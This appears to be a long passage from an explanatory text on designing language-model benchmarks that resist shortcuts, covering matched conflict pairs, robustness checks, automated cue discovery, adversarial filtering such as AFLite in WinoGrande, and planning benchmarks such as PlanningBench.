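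The best remedy is to build the tasks in pairs that differ as little as possible. In the earlier example, with nine cities and up to three flights allowed, both versions of the trip could start in A, with one required to finish in I and the other in B. The prompts differ by a single letter, but the alphabetical order solves only the version that finishes in I, and no grouped order solves the one that finishes in B. Both versions leave 5,040 orders for the other seven cities. Of these, 120 are valid when the trip finishes in I (24 with two flights and 96 with three) and 144 when it finishes in B, so a random guesser would do slightly better on the B version, which is the conflict instance. If a model solved 95 of the I versions and 12 of the B versions in 100 such pairs, then in at least 83 pairs it solved only the version that grouping can solve.

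When exact pairs are impossible, researchers can match the sets on measured features such as prompt length, number of constraints and length of the shortest plan. If finding the shortest plan is too slow, they can instead use h_add, the estimate that ignores names. Debnath and colleagues found that h_add ranked tasks clearly better than five simple statistics taken from the task descriptions.

Testing other solvers on the same examples can reveal differences in difficulty that these measures miss. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to paid online workers, who got 75% right when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. The examples on which the rule fails were therefore no harder for people overall, which makes it much more plausible that BERT did so badly on them because it followed the rule. For planning tasks, a conventional planning program could also serve as a comparison.

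Conflict instances require the intended reasoning and the others do not, and matching cannot remove this difference. A model that tries to plan but does it badly will therefore also do worse on conflict instances. Its invalid plans can help distinguish bad planning from use of the shortcut. If 80 of the model's 88 failed trips keep every region together, the model is almost certainly grouping cities by region, because only 1 in 280 random orders does so. If the failures instead include missing cities, impossible flights and wrong endpoints, weak planning or careless execution is the better explanation. Errors on HANS cannot be separated this way because the task has only two answers, so every error agrees with the rule.

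### Changes that should not matter

Shuffling a list of flights or rephrasing a request doesn't change which plans are valid, so if a model's score changes a lot, the model depends on how the problem is presented. Obfuscation, which replaces the names in a problem, tests in the same way whether the model depends on those names.

The change must not affect the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of hypotheses, and GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. They attribute the fall to reliance on negation words, which often mark contradictions. But the score also fell, to 67.4%, when they inserted "and red is red" or a similar phrase without negation five times, so the odd filler may explain much of the fall. A careful reader might also object that the premise does not mention colours and therefore cannot support the whole hypothesis.

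Scores also vary when nothing relevant has changed. When Han and colleagues restarted the same assistant on the same familiar tasks, it chose a different action on 3.0% of them. One apparent effect depended on the wording of the scenarios. When the assistant answered without reasoning, it recognised the need for a tool 12.4 points more often with a single-token answer than with a structured one. After language models reworded the scenarios, the difference shrank to 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher should therefore run the unchanged tasks several times, try several rewordings, and compare the variation between runs with the variation between wordings.

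Han and colleagues also had 15 pairs of tasks that differed only in dialect. With so few pairs, each one accounts for 6.7 points. All the pairs came from the dialect group, where the request often revealed the answer, so an assistant could pass both tasks in a pair by using the same cue.

If a score stays steady after the tasks are reworded, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a cue in the wording. Rewording doesn't test for a rule that exploits the structure of the tasks, such as grouping by region.

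### Written reasoning and internal states

Sometimes the shortcut appears in a model's written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini-Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and asked whether it followed that the professor had recommended the banker. The output matched the subsequence rule almost word for word, describing the hypothesis as a restatement of the premise and the two sentences as "syntactically identical", and then answered yes.

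Such an explanation can suggest shortcuts to test for, but the model may not have reached its answer through that reasoning. Han and colleagues planted a wrong conclusion at the end of the assistant's reasoning. The assistant favoured the action in the planted conclusion in only 10.3% of cases when it answered with a single token, and in 50.0% when it wrote a structured answer. The last line of a model's reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do. Written reasoning may still influence the answer, because the earlier reasoning was left in place and supported a different action.

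Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change the method it uses. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its score on constituent examples that break the rule rose from 80.0% to 94.0%, but its score on the equivalent subsequence examples fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. The written reasoning may therefore come from a different process than the one that produced the original score.

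Similarly, finding information in a network's internal states with a probe does not show that the network uses it, as BERT's failure on swapped subjects and objects illustrates. Changing the internal state, as in the AlgoTrace experiment on nearest-neighbour routes, is more informative, but it does not by itself show that the pattern behind the behaviour is also responsible for success on the benchmark in question. The evidence is most convincing when the model's output describes the rule, its score falls on matched conflict instances, and its wrong plans are the ones the rule would produce.

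### Searching for unknown shortcuts

The main weakness of these tests is that they mostly find shortcuts someone has already thought of. The exception is a partial-input baseline, which can reveal an unforeseen cue. A benchmark can pass all of them and still contain a pattern that nobody has noticed.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers. Their system works in four steps:

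1. A language model reads examples without their answers and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. The system runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that go with a particular answer in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives that answer too often when the pattern is present but the answer is wrong.
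4. Another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the system measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the associated answer.

On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including versions of the word-overlap rule and the negation cue that researchers had found by hand years earlier. The final step indicated that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained model of the same type, on six. Neither relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of one answer tenfold. The presence of a strong cue in a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a given model uses it.

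The method cannot find cues that are hard to express as short programs, such as topic or writing style. In a dataset of online comments with labels for eight identity groups, the patterns covered six groups and missed "male" and "female". On one set of preference data, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, and Ravuru and Srivastava cannot tell whether the data had no cues or only cues that the programs could not express. The rewriting step kept the correct answer in only 94 of 100 checked examples. Also, an edit that removes several patterns at once overstates the effect of each.

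Retraining BERT using the discovered patterns also left much of the problem unsolved. The best method raised BERT's HANS score from about 52% to 65%, where random guessing gives 50%. Training directly on HANS-like examples had brought BERT close to 100%, but that required knowing the shortcut in advance.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) looks for shortcuts by comparing images that a classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, with images it confidently gets right. A language model turns the differences into suspected shortcuts, such as a type of background, and an image editor changes that feature to test whether that affects the classifier's output. Retraining with these automatically generated edits outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but did worse than retraining with exact edits made for known shortcuts. Starting from mistakes is a weakness for benchmark makers,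 because a shortcut that works on every task in the benchmark causes no mistakes there.

Neither method searches for shortcuts in plans. To adapt them to planning, researchers could have a language model read sample tasks and write many short programs that each produce a plan, then score the programs with the validator. Any program that solved a large share of the tasks without comparing alternatives would be a candidate shortcut, and researchers could build conflict instances for it. The search would still cover only the rules that the language model proposed.

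Better search also cannot solve the problem in the stars and moons example, where several rules fit the same data. Alavi cites a 2022 result that no method can identify shortcuts in general from such data alone. Identifying them requires either outside knowledge about the intended reasoning or new tasks on which the competing rules give different answers.

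## Building tasks and scores that resist shortcuts

Benchmark authors control the program that generates the tasks, so they are well placed to include tasks on which competing rules give different answers. They can set the regions, endpoints and limits of each trip, run suspected shortcuts on it, and decide what to do with it before testing any model.

### The generation loop

The loop below does this for trips. Its shortcut programs might include grouping alone, grouping with the last city held back, and always going to the nearest unvisited city.

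```
set a quota for each group of tasks
while any group is below its quota:
    choose regions, endpoints, other constraints and a flight limit
    skip the task if it matches an earlier one apart from names
    run a complete solver on the task
    if the solver runs out of time:
        skip the task
    else if the solver proves that no valid plan exists:
        group = "impossible"
    else:
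        run each shortcut program and validate its plan
        group = "shortcut" if any plan passes, otherwise "resistant"
    if the group has room:
        shuffle the cities and flights in the prompt
        keep the task with its parameters and group
```

A complete solver always finds a plan if one exists, so a finished search without a plan proves the task impossible. If an author drops the tasks on which the solver times out, the benchmark includes only tasks the solver can handle. An author can avoid this limit by starting from a valid plan and choosing constraints that fit it. The plan may then leave traces in the prompt, as it did in NATURAL PLAN's flight pairs, which is one reason to shuffle lists in the prompt.

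The quotas matter because random generation may produce few resistant tasks. Suppose the program picks the first and last cities at random and allows one flight per region. Grouping fails only when both cities are in the same region. With three regions of three cities, this happens in 2/8, or 25%, of trips, but with ten such regions it happens in only 2/29, or about 7%. Filling a quota of 100 resistant trips would then take about 1,450 candidates.

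The generator also has to vary more than names. If every trip has three regions of three cities, fixed endpoints and a limit of three flights, only two distinct tasks exist, depending on whether the trip ends in the region where it started. A parameter that seems to control difficulty may not. For example, Katz and colleagues describe Blocksworld tasks with 7 to 20 blocks but plans of at most ten actions. Such a plan can move only five blocks, so the large tasks are much like the small ones.

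### Constraints that cut across the easy rule

Fixing the last city of the nine-city trip defeats pure grouping but not the patched version. Constraints that interact are harder to patch.

Suppose a trip covers 21 cities. A, B and C form the home region, and six other regions have 5, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 cities. The traveller must start in A, visit C eleventh and finish in B, with at most eight flights between regions. This leaves two gaps of nine places each. The home cities are visited at three separate points, so the trip takes eight flights even if the traveller visits each other region in a single stretch. No region can therefore be split, and the six regions must fill both gaps exactly. A program that keeps adding the largest region that fits would put 5 and 3 in the first gap, leaving one place that no region can fill. The only split that works is 5 + 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 + 3.

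With many gaps, this becomes a bin-packing problem, and no known method is always both fast and correct on such problems. The largest-first rule still solves some randomly generated versions, so it belongs on the list of shortcut programs.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds interacting constraints to shopping and travel tasks. Each task starts with a basic request, then adds the customer's wishes, and then adds obstacles that an agent can discover only by looking things up, such as closing days and coupon rules. Suppose a jacket costs $55, suitable shoes cost $40 or $45, and a coupon takes $20 off any order of at least $100. Picking the cheapest version of each item fails to find the lowest price, because the $40 shoes bring the total to $95, while the $45 shoes bring it to $100, which the coupon reduces to $80.

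Their program also adjusts the database until exactly one optimal solution remains. A scorer can then compare a shopping cart with that solution without rejecting an equally good cart. GPT-5.2's carts contained 84.8% of the right products on average, but only 54.2% of the carts were entirely right. One wrong product makes the whole cart wrong, so this gap doesn't show that the coupons caused the failures. Running a program that buys the cheapest acceptable version of each item would show how many tasks depend on the coupons.

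### Impossible tasks

A benchmark should also include tasks with no solution, some of them harder to recognise than TREK's missing hotels and flights. In the 21-city trip, for example, the six regions could have 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 cities. They would still contain 18 cities, but even numbers can't add up to nine. The prompt would look almost the same as the solvable one, so a model couldn't use its appearance to tell them apart. If every impossible trip instead had an unusually low flight limit, a model could refuse on that cue alone.

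As in TREK, authors should report scores on possible and impossible tasks separately and require a refusal to identify the conflict.

### Deleting, balancing or labelling

If a model solves 95% of the tasks that a shortcut solves and 30% of those the shortcut fails, its average score depends on how much weight the benchmark's author gives the easy tasks.

| Treatment | Shortcut tasks | Resistant tasks | Average |
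|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the generator's mix | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| Balance the groups | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Delete the shortcut tasks | 0% | 100% | 30% |

The first average predicts success on new tasks from the same generator. The second gives both groups equal weight, which may not match any real use. The third measures success only on tasks where the known shortcuts fail.

Deleting tasks that shortcuts can solve stops those shortcuts from raising the average score, and it removes tasks that no longer distinguish strong models. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

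A score of 30% on the resistant tasks alone doesn't show whether the model plans badly or often leaves out cities. If it also scores 95% on the easy trips, frequent omissions are a much less likely explanation, provided the two groups are similar in length and wording. Labelling the groups and reporting both scores is therefore usually the better choice, as long as each group is large enough. Readers can also reweight the scores to match their own tasks. With 20 resistant tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 points, and with 100 tasks the margin is about 9 points.

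Deletion can also change the mix of tasks in ways the author didn't intend. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos. For a model trained on similar questions, this lowered the score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so it grew because of which questions the filters removed. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the pruned version as a separate test rather than as a replacement.

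### Adversarial filtering in WinoGrande

Adversarial filtering automates deletion by using trained models instead of hand-written shortcut programs. WinoGrande, a set of questions about everyday situations, is a well-known early example. A typical question of this kind asks what is too large if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too large". Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

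By 2019, language models scored about 90% on a version of an older set of such questions, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid workers to write new ones in pairs and kept about 53,000 after checks. They trained RoBERTa, a leading model at the time, on 6,000 of these and then discarded them. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Their filtering method, AFLite, then worked as follows:

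1. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict answers from the embeddings, each on a random 10,000 questions.
2. For each question, find the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
3. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, counting only shares of at least 75%.
4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify.

This left 12,282 questions. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. Matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves gives the right answer.

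After training on about 41,000 questions, including those that AFLite had removed, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. When it trained on only the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept, it did no better than chance. It scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 questions from the larger set, so the smaller number of questions doesn't explain the drop. The model must have learned something from the removed questions that also works on the filtered test, whether a remaining cue or a real skill.

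*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) applied AFLite to the inference dataset SNLI, and model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. That drop is weak evidence of shortcuts, because removing examples that are easy for a model lowers scores whatever made them easy. The paper's results on HANS are more informative. A model trained on the third of SNLI that remained after filtering got 46.3% of the subsequence conflict instances right, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random third. Filtering apparently removed examples that encouraged the word-overlap rule.

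Models soon achieved high scores on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports a score of 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was prompted with only a few solved examples. AFLite removed patterns that simple classifiers could find in RoBERTa's embeddings, so later models may have used other patterns. They may also have become better at the intended reasoning, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

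AFLite also weakened the control that paired questions provide. A word association that gives the right answer to one question in a pair often gives the wrong answer to the other, but the filter could remove just one question. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions had lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly over half. Filters for planning tasks should keep or remove matched pairs together.

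### The case against filtering with models

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 tasks and never fail the same one. If a benchmark keeps only the 20 tasks that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although they did equally well on the full set. Researchers then have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". This filtering may also remove every task that tests a skill the first model has mastered.

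Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks directly, with better data collection, carefully checked labels, and larger or harder test sets. They also see a place for occasional adversarial competitions.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues provide evidence for part of the objection. They ran a version of AFLite with 18 models on four language datasets. The ranking of the tested models depended on which model did the filtering, and almost every model fell several places when it was also the filtering model. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may have come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

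Phang and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach viable. Stronger filtering models did produce tests that were harder for nearly all the models. Some instability in the rankings is also unsurprising, because the strongest filters lowered every model's score to between 35% and 45% on two datasets where guessing gives about 33%. With scores that close, small differences decide the ranking. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models at once, though this would not solve the problem of disputed labels.

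The objection is weaker when authors filter planning tasks with shortcut programs. A validator determines whether a plan is valid, which prevents most disputes over labels, and filtering with a stated rule doesn't target one model's particular mistakes. The concern about lost skills remains, since a trip that grouping can solve may still test whether a model reads dates correctly. Authors can avoid that loss by keeping such trips as a labelled subset.

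### Recommendations from automated planning

In their 2026 position paper, Katz and colleagues argue that researchers who test language models should adopt the methods of automated planning, the field that runs the International Planning Competition. They give priority to four recommendations:

- Specify exactly which planning problem the system has to solve.
- Use independently checkable evaluation whenever possible.
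- Compare the system with strong, relevant baselines.
- Test it on varied tasks of increasing difficulty, with controls for novelty.

They recommend creating new tasks with generators, which already exist for more than 60 PDDL task types. They prefer deterministic validators to language-model judges, and they recommend keeping the validator separate from the planner because checks inside the planner's own code may miss an action that the task doesn't allow. They also warn against relying on text generated by language models. In an early version of one benchmark, such text described the action "get-pop" (getting a soda) as "get population of an object".

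A baseline is fair only if it solves the same problem as the method being tested. A* search, a classic method for finding optimal plans, spends most of its effort proving that no better plan exists. Beating it at finding any valid plan therefore shows little, and a planner designed to find any valid plan is a better comparison. When the order of decisions doesn't matter, as in Sudoku, Katz and colleagues recommend a constraint solver instead, which would also make sense for NATURAL PLAN's calendar tasks.

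They also want authors to report full budgets, including time, memory, model calls, retries and repairs. A score means little without the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a valid plan on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time.

These measures don't replace shortcut baselines, since fresh tasks from the same generator can all share a shortcut.

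### Practical success against guarantees

Many people who build planning systems care more about whether a system works than about formal guarantees. If a language model keeps proposing plans and a validator rejects the bad ones, the user eventually gets a valid plan. Katz and colleagues accept that this can work when valid plans are common enough among the model's attempts, but object that valid plans often become extremely rare as tasks grow. A program that guesses orders at random needs 280 attempts on average in the first nine-city task, and about 190 million with 18 cities in six regions of three and a limit of five flights.

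Language models do much better than random guessing, so the rarity of valid plans among all possible plans doesn't show how often a model will find one. In October 2026, the leading models gave a valid plan in every sliding-puzzle trial. Cost per valid plan is a sensible measure for someone who only needs valid plans for tasks like those. Katz and colleagues ask for acceptance rates, budgets and tests on new tasks before anyone makes a broader claim about planning.

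They also consider the view that language models face a different kind of problem, with vague goals and actions whose effects nobody has specified. Scoring plans by strict validity might then penalise useful systems. They respond by defining a version of the problem in which correctness can be checked. This makes progress measurable but leaves out some of the open-ended work people use language models for.

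### PlanningBench

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates more than 30 types of task, from nurse rosters to evacuation routes. Twenty annotators and a group of researchers drew up the task types and sorted their constraints into three levels. Basic constraints include time windows and capacities, medium ones include fairness, and hard ones include recognising that a task is impossible.

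One language model writes a task and a checklist, a second tries to solve the task, and a third checks the answer. If the answer passes every check, the program makes the next version harder by changing the chances of drawing each level of constraint:

(p_b, p_m, p_h) → (p_b·e^(−ηα), p_m·e^(ηβ), p_h·e^(ηγ)), rescaled to add up to 1.

Here p_b, p_m and p_h are the probabilities of basic, medium and hard constraints, and the positive numbers η, α, β and γ set the size of the change. If ηα, ηβ and ηγ are all 0.5, starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 36%, 48% and 16%.

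This loop responds the same way whether the second model succeeded by planning or by using a shortcut. Extra constraints may leave the shortcut intact, since a trip with a tighter budget and stricter hotel rules can still go region by region. Running shortcut programs at the same step would show whether the shortcut still works. The loop also measures difficulty by a single model's failures, so Bowman and Dahl's objection applies to it in a milder form.

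The resulting test has 467 tasks. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92.35% of the checklist items on average but the whole checklist on only 63.17% of tasks. The judge was another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which goes against Katz and colleagues' advice. Small judging errors matter because a single failed item fails the whole task. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of satisfied items at random, a perfect plan with a ten-item checklist would pass only 82% of the time. Annotators also audited a batch of the generated tasks and found that 86.15% needed little or no revision, but this audit did not measure the judge's accuracy.

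Skills learned from the tasks do seem to carry over to other benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 300 of them, and the share of its TravelPlanner plans that passed every check rose from 28.85% to 46.86%. Training on human-written tasks raised it only to 33.86%. The model may have learned to check constraints more carefully rather than to look further ahead, since many TravelPlanner choices need little foresight.

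### What harder tasks cost

Tasks that resist shortcuts are often less realistic. For example, travellers rarely need to visit a particular city exactly eleventh, and shoppers rarely have a coupon that makes the more expensive shoes the better buy. A model's score on such tasks is a poor guide to how useful it is in everyday situations, so authors should also report results on a realistic mix of tasks.

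Harder tasks may also combine several abilities in one score, a problem that Katz and colleagues call capability entanglement. A model can fail because it misread a long prompt, made an arithmetic error, misused a tool or planned badly. In *PlanningBench*, GPT-5.4's score fell from 64.0% on the shortest prompts to 50.6% on the longest. In Zhao and colleagues' error analysis, most of each model's failures fell into a single category that covers both miscalculations and bad assignments, so the analysis doesn't isolate planning errors. Katz and colleagues recommend reporting each stage separately or using controlled variants, such as the same trip with and without irrelevant details.

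Filtering can also create new shortcuts. Suppose the answers to 100 counting questions are all 2, 3, 4 or 5, and 60 of them are 2. Always answering 2 scores 60%. If an author deletes those 60 questions, 2 is never right, and a model that learns this can guess correctly a third of the time instead of a quarter. Keeping 13 of the 60 would nearly balance the answers. Similarly, if an author deletes every trip that grouping solves, the remaining trips may all end in the region where they began. A model could then always split the first region without checking where the trip ends.

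For this reason, Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the search for cues after each round of deletion. They train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, score it on the rest, and rotate until they have scored it on every question. On the original VSI-Bench, this training raised the model's score without the videos from 24.7 to 42.7. They advise repeating the test on any refined version before release, but they did not do so for their own pruned version. A trip benchmark could be tested the same way, with the endpoints removed from the prompts. If a model still learned to split the first region at the right times, the filter would have left a cue, and the benchmark's author could return to the generation loop with a new rule to test.
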